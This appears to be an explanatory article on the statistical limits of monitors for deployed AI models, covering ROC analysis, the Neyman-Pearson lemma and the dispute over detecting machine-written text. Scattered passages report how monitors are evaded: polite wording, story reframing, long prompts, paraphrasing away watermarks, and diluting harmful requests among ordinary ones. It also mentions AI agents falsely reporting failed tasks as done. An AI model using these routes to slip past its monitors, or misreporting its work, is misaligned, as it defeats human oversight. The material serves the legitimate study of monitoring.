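# Performance limits of monitors for deployed AI models

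## What a monitor decides and how its errors are counted

A monitor for a deployed AI model is a rule that reads some record of the model's work and decides whether to raise an alarm. The record may contain the model's inputs, its outputs, or the values it computes internally. A monitor can miss a failure, or it can raise a false alarm when nothing is wrong. Making it more sensitive reduces missed failures but increases false alarms. For a given record and false alarm rate, there is a limit to how far any rule can reduce missed failures.

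The word "monitoring" often covers more than this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses it for any measurement of an AI system once the system is at least partly in operation. The report sorts monitoring into six categories, from infrastructure upkeep to legal compliance. Limits on alarms matter most for functionality monitoring, which checks that a system still works as intended, and for security monitoring, which concerns attacks and misuse.

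### Single cases and streams

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a classifier that reads exchanges between users and the company's language model, Claude, and flags those with harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Other monitors predict mistakes. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tests a confidence score that estimates whether a language model's answer to a question is correct and requires generating the answer only once. A low score can serve as an alarm. To tell whether the model as a whole has become less accurate, an operator needs a baseline from an earlier period and a margin below it that triggers a review. Participants in NIST's workshops asked for both and called the margin a "deviation threshold".

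The harm classifier and the confidence score are case monitors. Each gives a verdict on a single exchange or answer, and each verdict can be scored as right or wrong separately. An alarm on falling accuracy is a stream alarm, which gives a verdict on a run of cases. A failure here is a change in the error rate, not a single wrong answer, because a model that is right 90% of the time is expected to get about 50 of every 500 answers wrong.

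Errors therefore take a different form when a monitor watches a stream. Suppose the operator checks answers in separate batches of 500 and raises an alarm when accuracy in a batch drops below 87%. A model whose true accuracy is still 90% will set off that alarm by chance in roughly one batch in eighty. If accuracy really falls, the alarm may come several batches late, so late alarms count as errors along with missed ones. The operator also needs to know which answers were right, and Rao and colleagues report that such labels are often late, costly or missing. The error rates below are for case monitors.

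### The view and the two distributions

The view is the part of the record that a monitor can read. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares several monitors that look for requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts to Gemini, Google's language model. Some are probes, small classifiers whose view consists of Gemini's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a middle layer of the model computes for each piece of the prompt. Others are language models whose view is the text of the same prompt. Neither view includes Gemini's reply, so both kinds of monitor would miss a harmful reply to an innocent-looking prompt. Cunningham and colleagues widened a view to include both the prompt and the output, because some outputs look harmless unless they are read with the prompt. Their earlier system had one classifier for the prompt and another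 that read only the output.

A failure is a case that deserves an alarm, and every other case is normal. P0 gives the probability of each possible view when the case is normal, and P1 gives the probability of each when it is a failure. These are the class-conditional distributions of the view, and a monitor can tell failures from normal cases only to the extent that P0 and P1 differ.

P1 depends on which cases are judged to be failures. In *The First Token Knows*, another language model marks the answers using a reference list, so any marking mistakes affect the measured error rates. The choice of population matters at least as much. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) notes that a monitor of harmful requests adds protection only where the model would have complied. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, looks acceptable on an ordinary benchmark of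 harmful requests but misses nineteen in twenty of those that the model would answer. Both results are correct because each describes a different P1. The results differ because the model and the monitor both respond to blunt wording, so politely phrased requests get past both.

### Errors at one threshold

Most monitors compute a score that is higher for more suspicious cases and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), for example, a model returns the probability that a response contains a hallucination (a made-up or unsupported statement) and labels the response as hallucinated if that probability is above 0.5.

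In an invented example, a monitor scores ten cases. The five failures score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and the five normal cases score 0.80, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. With the threshold at 0.65, the monitor raises four alarms, three of them on failures.

| Term | What it measures | Other names | Value at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | share of failures that set off an alarm | true positive rate, recall, sensitivity | 3/5 |
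| Miss rate | share of failures that do not | false negative rate | 2/5 |
| False-alarm rate | share of normal cases that set off an alarm | false positive rate, one minus specificity | 1/5 |
| Precision | share of alarms that fall on failures | positive predictive value | 3/4 |
| Flag rate | share of all cases that set off an alarm | alert rate | 4/10 |
| Prevalence | share of all cases that are failures | base rate | 5/10 |

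The detection rate and the miss rate add up to one and depend on P1 alone. The false-alarm rate depends on P0 alone. A published rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which population it was measured on. For example, at a single threshold, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for closer study raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.71% of harmless questions about computer security. It missed 8.58% of short, plainly worded attack prompts, but 42.46% of those that a language model had rewritten as stories to disguise the request.

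The choice of threshold depends on how much each kind of error matters. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on the false-alarm rate for ordinary prompts, 5 on each miss rate and 2 on the false-alarm rate for harmless security questions. They wanted almost no alarms on everyday traffic but could tolerate occasional ones on security questions. A team more concerned about misses would choose different weights and report different error rates for the same monitor score.

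### The ROC curve and the area under it

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so it can be used to judge the score apart from any one threshold. *ROC Analysis* (Flach, 2016) gives a method for drawing the curve that needs only the order of the cases. The curve starts in the bottom left corner of the plot and follows the cases from highest to lowest score, going one step up for each failure and one step right for each normal case. For the ten cases, each step is a fifth of the axis.

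| Threshold just below | Case | Step | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | failure | up | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | failure | up | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.80 | normal | right | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.70 | failure | up | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.60 | failure | up | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.50 | normal | right | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.40 | normal | right | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.30 | failure | up | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.20 | normal | right | 0.8 | 1 |
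| 0.10 | normal | right | 1 | 1 |

The AUROC is the area under this staircase. Each of the five steps to the right adds a column 0.2 wide. The columns are 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1 high, so the total area is 0.80.

Counting pairs gives the same number. Five failures and five normal cases make 25 pairs with one of each. Two failures score above the normal case at 0.80, four score above each of those at 0.50 and 0.40, and all five score above each of the remaining two. The failure therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, or 0.80. The AUROC is thus the probability that a randomly drawn failure scores higher than a randomly drawn normal case, with a tie counting as half. It is 1 when every failure outranks every normal case and 0.5 when the score carries no information.

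Real scores often do no better than the invented ones. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compares many scores for detecting false claims in long answers. The best had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80, depending on the model and the data set. This means that in a fifth to a third of pairs of one true and one false claim, the true claim looked at least as suspicious as the false one.

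A judge can do well on one AUROC and badly on another, depending on which two groups the pairs come from. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* derives two AUROCs from one probability. The first compares hallucinated responses with sound ones. The second compares the judge's correct decisions with its errors, to test whether the judge is less confident when it is wrong.

The area also does not show the shape of the curve. Flach gives an example with twenty scored cases, ten of each class, in which 80 of the 100 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is again 0.80. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.2, his scores reach a detection rate of 0.7, compared with 0.8 for the ten cases above. For an operator who can tolerate only a few false alarms, only the left edge of the curve matters.

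Ten cases are far too few for a real evaluation. If the failure that scored 0.30 had scored 0.05, the AUROC would have been 0.72. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) had the same problem when it tested four detectors of wrong answers on small language models. The models got so few of the 200 questions right that each AUROC was based on only 5 to 12 correct answers, and the 95% confidence intervals were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide. On one model, the detectors' AUROCs ranged from 0.691 to 0.836, but there was still not enough evidence to distinguish the best detector from the runners-up.

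With more cases, the steps shrink and the staircase approaches a smooth curve that depends only on how the scores are distributed under P0 and P1. The detection rate at a threshold is then the share of the failures' score distribution above it, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for normal cases. Flach drew 25 scores for each class from bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 for normal cases and 2 for failures, and sorted them into five bins. A threshold at 1 gave a detection rate of 0.72 and a false-alarm rate of 0.08, while the bell curves give 0.84 and 0.16 at the same threshold.

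### Prevalence and precision

The ROC curve leaves out how common failures are. For whoever has to read the alarms, that can matter more than anything on the curve. With prevalence π, detection rate D and false-alarm rate F,

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F),

and the denominator is the flag rate. At the threshold of 0.65 the ten cases gave D = 0.6 and F = 0.2, with a precision of 75%. Suppose that in use only 1% of cases are failures. Then 10,000 cases contain 100 failures, of which the monitor catches 60, and 9,900 normal cases, of which it flags 1,980. Precision falls to about 3%, though the monitor and both of its error rates are the same as before.

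For this reason *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial service that screens text for harm, reports precision at assumed prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10% alongside the precision on its balanced test sets. It calculates the estimates for the assumed prevalences from the lower end of the confidence interval for the detection rate and the upper end for the false-alarm rate, so they are conservative.

One can also run the formula backwards to estimate the prevalence and the false-alarm rate. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests a detector of false successes, runs in which an AI agent reports a failed task as done. When the detector flags the most suspicious 10% of runs, it finds 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags are right. Out of 1,000 runs, it flags 100, of which 50 are false successes. Those 50 are 72% of the total, so there must be about 69 false successes,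 a prevalence of 7%. The other 50 flags fall on the roughly 931 runs that were not false successes, so a false-alarm rate of only about 5.4% is enough to make half the flags wrong.

Developers can measure a monitor's flag rate on live traffic without knowing which cases are failures, so it is easy to mistake for the false-alarm rate. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in production traffic, but some of those flags may have been correct. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate cannot be much above 0.05%. The miss rate could still be high, because a monitor that never flagged anything would have a flag rate of zero and miss every failure.

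### From calibration to use

Developers measure a monitor's error rates and set its threshold on one dataset, then use the monitor on another. Distribution shift is any difference between the two datasets in the distributions that the measurements relied on. For example, a simple probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks inside very long prompts.

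Stationarity is the assumption that the distributions used to derive a bound or set a threshold are still those of the deployed system. Without this assumption, a false-alarm rate measured on last month's traffic may not apply to current traffic.

Three questions about any monitor follow. The first is how good a monitor with the same view could be. The limit is the ROC envelope, a curve that no rule can rise above while P0 and P1 stay fixed. The second is how much better than chance the monitor performs, where chance is the diagonal of the plot, which a rule can reach by ignoring the record and raising alarms at random. The third is whether either answer still holds in deployment, where the normal cases, the failures and the prevalence can each change independently.

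## The best trade-off any monitor can reach

The ROC envelope is the best trade-off between catching failures and raising false alarms that any monitor can reach with the information it sees. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which shows that the rules that reach this limit rank cases by likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence is under failure than under normal operation.

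Names for the envelope vary. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls it the "ROC curve", a term most evaluations use for the curve of a single score. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) calls it the "Neyman-Pearson function" and defines it as the largest detection rate of any classifier whose false-alarm rate stays at or below a given level.

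### Ranking by likelihood ratio

Suppose the monitor's view of each case can take only four values. The table gives the probability of each value among normal cases and among failures. The last two columns show what happens as an operator adds values to the list that sets off an alarm, starting with the value that has the highest likelihood ratio.

| Value | P0 | P1 | Likelihood ratio | False-alarm rate so far | Detection rate so far |
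|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 15 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 3.75 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |

Flagging a value adds P0 to the false alarm rate and P1 to the detection rate. Values 3 and 4 add equally to the detection rate, but value 3 adds four times as much to the false alarm rate, so an operator who can tolerate few false alarms should flag value 4 first. The likelihood ratio, P1/P0, is the increase in detection rate per unit increase in false alarm rate.

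To prove that no better rule exists, let a(x) be the probability that a rule raises an alarm on seeing value x. It is 1 if the rule always raises one, 0 if it never does, and between 0 and 1 if the choice is random. The false-alarm rate F is the sum of a(x)P0(x) over all values, and the detection rate D is the sum of a(x)P1(x). Choose a threshold t, and let a* be a rule that always raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio is above t, never does when it is below t, and may do either when it equals t. Call its rates F* and D*. The lemma is that no rule with a false-alarm rate of F* or less has a detection rate above D*.

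1. For any other rule a and each value x, multiply a*(x) − a(x) by P1(x) − tP0(x).
2. This product is never negative. Where the ratio is above t, a*(x) is 1, so neither factor is negative. Where the ratio is below t, a*(x) is 0, so neither factor is positive. Where the ratio equals t, the second factor is zero.
3. Adding up the products over all values gives (D* − D) − t(F* − F) ≥ 0.
4. If F is no larger than F*, then t(F* − F) is at least zero, so D* is at least as large as D.

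With t = 2, for example, the rule raises an alarm on values 3 and 4, so no rule with this view can catch more than 60% of failures while raising false alarms on at most 10% of normal cases. If the view varies continuously, the proof is the same with integrals in place of sums.

The best rule depends only on the order of the likelihood ratios and a threshold. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* notes that any increasing function of the ratio, such as its logarithm, leads to the same decisions. A monitor can therefore achieve the best possible trade-off even if its scores are badly wrong as probabilities.

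The same textbook gives the best alarm threshold when the relative harm of the two errors is known. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm and the prevalence is π, expected loss is lowest when the monitor raises an alarm at likelihood ratios of at least (1 − π)/(πk). At a prevalence of 1% and k = 50, the threshold is 1.98, so values 3 and 4 trigger alarms. At k = 20, it is 4.95, so only value 4 does. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 99, which is above every ratio in the table, so the monitor with the lowest expected loss never raises an alarm. Changing k or the prevalence can change which point on the envelope is best for the operator, but it doesn't change the envelope itself.

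### Why the envelope is concave

The table plots as a curve of straight segments from (0, 0) through (0.02, 0.30), (0.10, 0.60) and (0.30, 0.80) to (1, 1). Each segment's slope is the likelihood ratio of the value it adds. *Identifying Phase Space Boundaries with Voronoi Tessellations* (2016), a physics paper, uses this to argue for the lemma geometrically, since the curve rises as high as possible if the steepest segments come first. The slopes can then only fall from left to right, so the envelope is concave, meaning it never bends upwards.

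An operator can reach the points inside a segment by randomising. Suppose the false-alarm rate can be at most 5%. Raising an alarm only on value 4 gives a rate of 2%, and always raising one on value 3 as well gives 10%. If the monitor always raises an alarm on value 4 and does so on value 3 with probability 3/8, the false-alarm rate is 0.02 + 3/8 × 0.08 = 0.05 and the detection rate is 0.30 + 3/8 × 0.30 ≈ 0.41. Choosing at random between any two rules gives a weighted average of their false-alarm rates and of their detection rates, which is a point on the line joining the two rules' points.

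The curve of an actual score can fall below such a line. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) shows that the optimal curve must be concave but other curves need not be. For example, a monitor that ranks value 3 above value 4 has a curve through (0.08, 0.30) and (0.10, 0.60), which is steeper on its second segment than on its first. At a false-alarm rate of 0.08, its operator could detect 48% of failures instead of 30% by ignoring the ranking and raising an alarm with probability 0.8 on either value and never on any other. The envelope at that rate is 52.5%.

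### Total variation distance and the area

The total variation distance (TV) between P0 and P1 is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. A rule that does not randomise raises an alarm on a fixed set of values. Its detection rate, D, is the probability of that set under P1, and its false-alarm rate, F, is the probability of that set under P0, so its detection advantage, D − F, cannot exceed TV. A rule that randomises averages over such rules, so it cannot exceed TV either. A rule that raises an alarm wherever P1 is larger than P0 has a detection advantage equal to TV.

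In the example, values 3 and 4 together have probability 0.60 among failures and 0.10 among normal cases, so TV is 0.5. Adding value 2 does not change the difference, because it is equally common in both groups. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate, D, and the share of normal cases without an alarm, 1 − F, so it equals 1/2 + (D − F)/2. The best possible balanced accuracy is therefore 1/2 + TV/2, or 0.75 here. Equivalently, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate must add up to at least 1 − TV.

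TV also limits the area under the envelope, from both sides.

- **Upper limit.** The detection rate can be at most F + TV, and it can never be more than 1. The highest curve that satisfies both conditions runs parallel to the diagonal until it reaches the top of the plot. Above it is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so the area below is 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which equals 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.
- **Lower limit.** Somewhere the envelope passes through a point where D − F equals TV. Because it is concave, it lies on or above the two straight lines from that point to (0, 0) and (1, 1). The triangle between those lines and the diagonal has area TV/2, so the best AUROC is at least 1/2 + TV/2.

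When TV = 0.5, the best AUROC lies between 0.75 and 0.875. In the example, the areas under the four segments are 0.003, 0.036, 0.14 and 0.63, which add up to a best AUROC of 0.809.

Both limits are attainable. A view with two values always reaches the lower limit. The upper limit requires an unusual pair of distributions. With TV = 0.5, half of the failures must look unlike anything in normal operation, half of the normal cases must look unlike any failure, and the remaining halves must have the same distribution. The three cases below all have a TV of 0.5.

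| View | Best AUROC | Best detection rate at 2% false alarms | Best detection rate at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two values, P0 = (0.7, 0.3), P1 = (0.2, 0.8) | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| The four-value example | 0.809 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Three values, P0 = (0.5, 0.5, 0), P1 = (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.875 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the best detection rate varies tenfold even though TV stays the same, so TV alone is a poor guide for an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms. In *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences*, Mullhaupt and Peng (2025) replace D − F with D − γF, where γ is a weight on false alarms, and find its largest possible value for each γ. For γ = 5 in the four-value example, the largest value comes from raising an alarm only on value 4, which gives 0.30 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.20. Every monitor must therefore satisfy D ≤ 0.20 + 5F. At F = 0.02 this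 limit is 0.30, exactly on the envelope, while the limit from TV is 0.52. Mullhaupt and Peng prove that the lines for all weights together trace out the whole envelope.

### Coarser and finer views

If a monitor's view leaves out part of the record, its envelope can stay the same or fall, but it cannot rise. A monitor with the full record could ignore the extra detail and apply the same rule, so it can reach every pair of error rates that a monitor with the partial view can.

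Suppose the monitor in the example can detect only whether the value is 1. P0 becomes (0.7, 0.3) and P1 becomes (0.2, 0.8), which is the two-value view in the table above. TV stays at 0.5, because the event "not value 1" already gave the largest difference. The AUROC falls from 0.809 to 0.75, and the best detection rate at 2% false alarms falls from 30% to about 5%, because the monitor can no longer pick out value 4. A view that did not separate value 1 from value 4 would lose more, lowering TV to 0.22.

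The probes that Kramár and colleagues tested on Gemini read the model's hidden states. The model computes these states from the prompt, so they contain no information about the request that the prompt lacks. The envelope for a monitor that reads the prompt is therefore at least as high as the envelope for a probe. If a probe does better in practice, it is because the model has already done computation that the other monitor would have to do itself. When the model generates its output partly at random, the prompt does not fully determine the output, so a monitor that reads both can have a higher envelope than one that reads only the prompt.

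### Repeated observations

A monitor may also receive several observations from the same source, such as several posts from one account. If they are independent and all come from P0 or all from P1, their joint likelihood ratio is the product of the individual ratios. In the example, using two observations instead of one raises TV from 0.5 to 0.65 and the best AUROC from 0.809 to 0.902. At a 2% false alarm rate, the best detection rate rises from 30% to 49%.

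For larger numbers, listing all the combinations becomes tedious, but a short argument gives a lower limit on TV. One minus TV is the overlap of the two distributions, found by taking the smaller of P0(x) and P1(x) for each value and adding up. The smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product. The overlap is therefore at most

ρ = the sum over x of √(P0(x)P1(x)),

a quantity called the Hellinger affinity. It is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have no value in common. For n independent observations the affinity is ρⁿ, so TV is at least 1 − ρⁿ. In the example ρ is 0.807 and ρ¹⁰ is 0.116. Ten observations thus give a TV of at least 0.88, and with it a best AUROC of at least 0.94. Mullhaupt and Peng obtain this limit as a special case of a more general one.

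Independence matters here. Ten copies of one observation contain no more information than a single copy, and TV would stay at 0.5.

### The dispute over machine-written text

Two papers from 2023 apply these results to detectors of text written by language models and draw opposite conclusions. Here a "failure" is a text written by a model, so P1 is the distribution of machine text and P0 is the distribution of human text.

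*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proves that the AUROC of any detector, for any two distributions, is at most 1/2 + TV − TV²/2. If TV is 0.2, no detector of single texts can have an AUROC above 0.68. A plagiarism detector can catch 90% of machine texts with false alarms on 1% of human texts only if TV is at least 0.89. The paper also shows that the AUROC limit cannot be improved in general, by constructing, for any distribution of human text, a distribution of machine text and a detector that reach it. The two distributions are the kind of pair in the last row of the table above.

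This makes detection impossible only if TV is small. To argue that it will be, Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced models imitate a given body of human text more closely. They support this assumption with two experiments. In the first, they generated artificial text of three tokens (units of text) from known probabilities and trained small neural networks of various sizes on 20,000 samples. The exact TV between the true distribution and the learned one fell as the networks grew. In the second, they compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with WebText, the collection of web pages it was meant to imitate. Real text has too many possible sequences to count, so they sorted all tokens into five groups of roughly equal size and replaced each token with its group's label. The estimated TV again fell as model size increased, at every sequence length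 they tried.

The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because replacing tokens with five labels can lower TV but not raise it. Even with perfect estimates, the experiment would give only a lower limit on the TV between the full texts, and that limit can fall without the TV itself falling. Larger models might match the broad pattern of the groups more closely while still differing from human writers in their choice of words. Also, not all models are designed to imitate human writers. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that helps people with moderate English to write better, whose text would differ from theirs by design.

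Chakraborty and colleagues accept the limit for a single text, but their main reply is that a detector can often collect many texts, such as all the posts of a suspected bot. Their proof uses an event that occurs with probability p + δ in machine text and p in human text, where δ is the TV for one sample. The detector counts how often the event occurs in n independent samples and raises an alarm if the share is above p + δ/2. The chance of each kind of error is at most exp(−nδ²/2). The TV for the whole set is therefore at least 1 − 2exp(−nδ²/2), which approaches 1 as n grows for any δ above zero.

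The last step of the proof contains a slip. Chakraborty and colleagues treat the upper limit on AUROC as the AUROC that the best detector actually has, and they describe likelihood-ratio detectors as reaching it for any two distributions. Those detectors do reach the limit on total error, 1 − TV, but in the four-value example the best AUROC is 0.809 and the upper limit 0.875. The conclusion survives with a small repair. Using the lower limit, 1/2 + TV/2, one finds that

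n = (2/δ²) ln(1/(1 − A))

samples are enough for an AUROC of A. For δ = 0.1 and A = 0.9, that is 461 samples. Chakraborty and colleagues present their own formula as the number of samples that a detector requires, but the proof shows only that this number is sufficient.

A detector may need far fewer samples, because TV does not determine how quickly evidence builds up. For example, two hypothetical differences between human and machine text could each have a TV of 0.1. In the first, a tenth of machine texts contain a phrase that no human ever writes. After 22 samples, the phrase has a 90% chance of having appeared at least once, with no false alarms, so the TV has risen to 0.9. In the second, a common word appears in 45% of human texts and 55% of machine texts, and a detector would need about 270 samples to reach the same TV.

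Mullhaupt and Peng (2025), in their work on hypothesis tests in general, use the Hellinger affinity ρ to bound the TV of n independent samples, which lies between 1 − ρⁿ and √(1 − ρ²ⁿ). The affinity is 0.949 for the telltale phrase and 0.995 for the common word. After 22 samples of the common word, the TV can be at most 0.45. Predicting whether more samples will make a weak detector useful therefore requires the affinity as well as the TV for a single text.

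Sadasivan and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that independent samples may not be available. Sentences in one document depend on each other, a teacher cannot ask a student to write the same assignment many times, and a bot's posts may include passages edited by a person. Such edits matter because the proof requires every sample to come from the same distribution, and an account that mixes human and machine posts fits neither P0 nor P1.

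Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a theorem for dependent samples. It divides the text into independent groups, such as the topics of a long document, and assigns the sentences within each group a strength of dependence between 0 and 1. The formula for the required number of samples includes a term that grows with the number of samples. If all groups have the same size c and the same strength r, the formula gives a finite number only when r(c − 1)/c is less than δ/2. If a long document forms a single group and δ = 0.1, r must be below about 0.05. With many independent groups, one can avoid this limit by treating each group as one observation and applying the theorem for independent samples. This does not work with a single group, so the theorem for dependent samples does not show that the author of a long enough essay can always be identified.

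The paper's experiments show detection improving with length. GPT-2 continued the openings of 500 news articles and 500 Wikipedia paragraphs. Estimating TV from single words gave a corresponding AUROC of 58%, and estimating it from six-word sequences gave 97%. Part of that rise may be an artefact of small samples, since six-word sequences rarely recur and even two sets of human passages would share few of them. A test on existing detectors does not have this weakness. For two detectors from OpenAI and one called ZeroGPT, AUROC rose from around 50% to 90% as the texts became longer. Machine paraphrasing lowered the performance of one of these detectors by about 15%, but that detector still improved with length.

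Longer text gives a monitor a finer view, however, while the theorem is about independent samples. Chakraborty and colleagues tested independent samples by giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one, which raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. This gain is surprisingly large, because if the classifier's scores followed two bell curves of equal width, adding two independent scores would raise the AUROC to only about 0.81. Pairing the texts also changed the classifier's training data, which may explain some of the difference.

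A developer can also increase TV on purpose by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words that a detector can look for. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that a larger TV reduces the number of samples needed for detection. Sadasivan and colleagues reply by applying the same inequality to a second model that rewrites the watermarked text. If its rewrites are close in distribution to those a person would produce, the TV between the two is small. The share of the model's rewrites that the detector flags can exceed the share of human rewrites it flags by at most this TV. The detector must therefore either miss most of the model's rewrites or often flag human writing by mistake.

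The two positions are mathematically compatible, and a survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), presents both results within one framework. TV for a single text can fall as models improve while TV for a large collection stays close to 1. The remaining dispute is over how close machine text comes to human text, which also depends on whose writing counts as normal, and over how many independent samples a detector can get. Even if TV for a single text is small, an investigator with hundreds of posts from one automated account has a good chance of detecting it, unlike a teacher with one essay. A monitor that judges each exchange with a deployed model separately has the same limitation as the teacher. One that pools an account's exchanges may do better, provided the user does not hide a few harmful requests among many ordinary ones.

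### Limited knowledge and limited computation

The lemma assumes that someone knows P0 and P1 exactly. That is easy to imagine with four values, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴¹⁰ passages of 300 tokens, almost none of which will ever appear twice. A developer therefore has to estimate the likelihood ratios from a finite sample of cases, and ranking them incorrectly puts the monitor's performance below the envelope.

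Ranking two values in the wrong order can barely lower a monitor's AUROC but greatly reduce the share of failures it catches at a low false-alarm rate. The monitor that ranked value 3 above value 4 has an AUROC of 0.791, close to the best possible 0.809. But at a false-alarm rate of 2% it catches only 7.5% of failures, compared with 30% on the envelope. A developer could make this mistake by having too few recorded failures to notice that value 4 is more suspicious than value 3. Randomising between no alarm and an alarm whenever either value occurs would raise the detection rate to 12%, but the developer has to learn the correct order to reach 30%.

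Even someone who knew both distributions might be unable to compute the likelihood ratio in a reasonable time. Sadasivan and colleagues discuss an example that arose from an objection by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Language models choose their words using a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. With a 128-bit seed, a model can produce at most about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different answers to a given prompt. That is a tiny fraction of all possible passages, and a person would almost never write one of them by chance. TV between human and machine text is therefore close to 1, so the upper limit on AUROC rules out almost nothing.

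But to exploit this, a detector would have to find out whether any seed produces the text it is given. There are too many seeds to try, and a cryptographically secure generator leaves no practical shortcut. Sadasivan and colleagues therefore define a computational version of TV, which takes the maximum only over events that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. They prove that the computational TV between human text and the model's actual output exceeds the ordinary TV for a truly random version of the model by at most a negligible amount. So if the truly random version would be hard to tell from a human writer, the real model is also hard for any polynomial-time detector to tell from one, even though the envelope for unlimited computation is almost perfect.

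## What chance performance is and how to compare a monitor with it

Chance performance is what an operator can get without any view, whereas the envelope is the best a monitor can do with the view it has. A chance monitor's alarms are independent of failure, so it is as likely to raise an alarm on a normal case as on a failure.

The simplest chance monitor ignores the record and flags each case at random with a fixed probability. Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023), in *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification*, call such a rule "input-independent" and argue that any new model should beat it, because the model can use information from the input. A monitor that reads the record can still be at chance. For example, a monitor that flags every prompt containing a semicolon is at chance if such prompts are equally common among failures and normal cases. If the total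 variation distance (TV) between the distributions of records for failures and normal cases is zero, no monitor can do better than chance.

Let q be the flag rate, the share of cases on which a monitor raises an alarm. If alarms are independent of failure, the monitor flags a share q of the failures and the same share of the normal cases. The detection rate D and the false-alarm rate F then both equal q, which puts the monitor on the diagonal of the ROC plot. Raising q from 0 to 1 moves it along the diagonal from (0, 0), where the monitor never raises an alarm, to (1, 1), where it always does.

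### Chance values of common measures

van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, work out how random alarms score on about twenty measures. Their random monitor picks a fixed number of cases from the test set and flags those. The table gives the expected values for the measures that matter most here, with π for the prevalence, and adds the areas under two curves.

| Measure | Value at chance | Depends on |
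|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | q | flag rate |
| False-alarm rate | q | flag rate |
| Detection advantage | 0 | neither |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | neither |
| AUROC | 0.5 | neither |
| Precision | π | prevalence |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | π | prevalence |
| Accuracy | qπ + (1 − q)(1 − π) | both |
| F1 | 2qπ/(q + π) | both |

The precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate as the threshold varies. *Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (2020) gives the area under this curve expected by chance. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate.

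Accuracy is the easiest of these to misread. At a prevalence of 1%, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) reports a similar problem with six AI models answering yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. The correct answer was yes for 79% of the questions, so a model that always answered yes would have had an error rate of 21%. Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT had the lowest error rates, 20.8% and 20.9%, but their balanced accuracies were 52.7% and 50.0%, close to chance. GPT-5.1 had a higher error rate, 29.8%, but its balanced accuracy was 74.2%.

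The reference for F1 is less obvious. Random alarms get their highest F1 by flagging everyone, which gives 0.629 in a data set of 303 people, 139 of whom had heart disease. van de Bijl and colleagues trained five standard algorithms on nine tenths of this data set and tested them on the rest. Two of them, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, did worse on this type of score than the best random alarms. The paper calls such a result a major warning sign, but the result does not prove that a classifier is at chance. A monitor that caught half of the patients at a 10% false-alarm rate would have an F1 of only 0.618, although its detection advantage would be 0.4. F1 does not count the healthy people a monitor correctly leaves unflagged, so flagging everyone is hard to beat when nearly half of the cases are positive.

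A monitor with an AUROC of 0.5 can still detect failures better than chance. If half of the failures score above every normal case and the other half score below every normal case, the AUROC is 0.5, but a threshold just above the normal cases would catch half of the failures with no false alarms. A monitor with an AUROC well below 0.5 is also informative, because the operator could reverse its ranking.

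### References that move with prevalence

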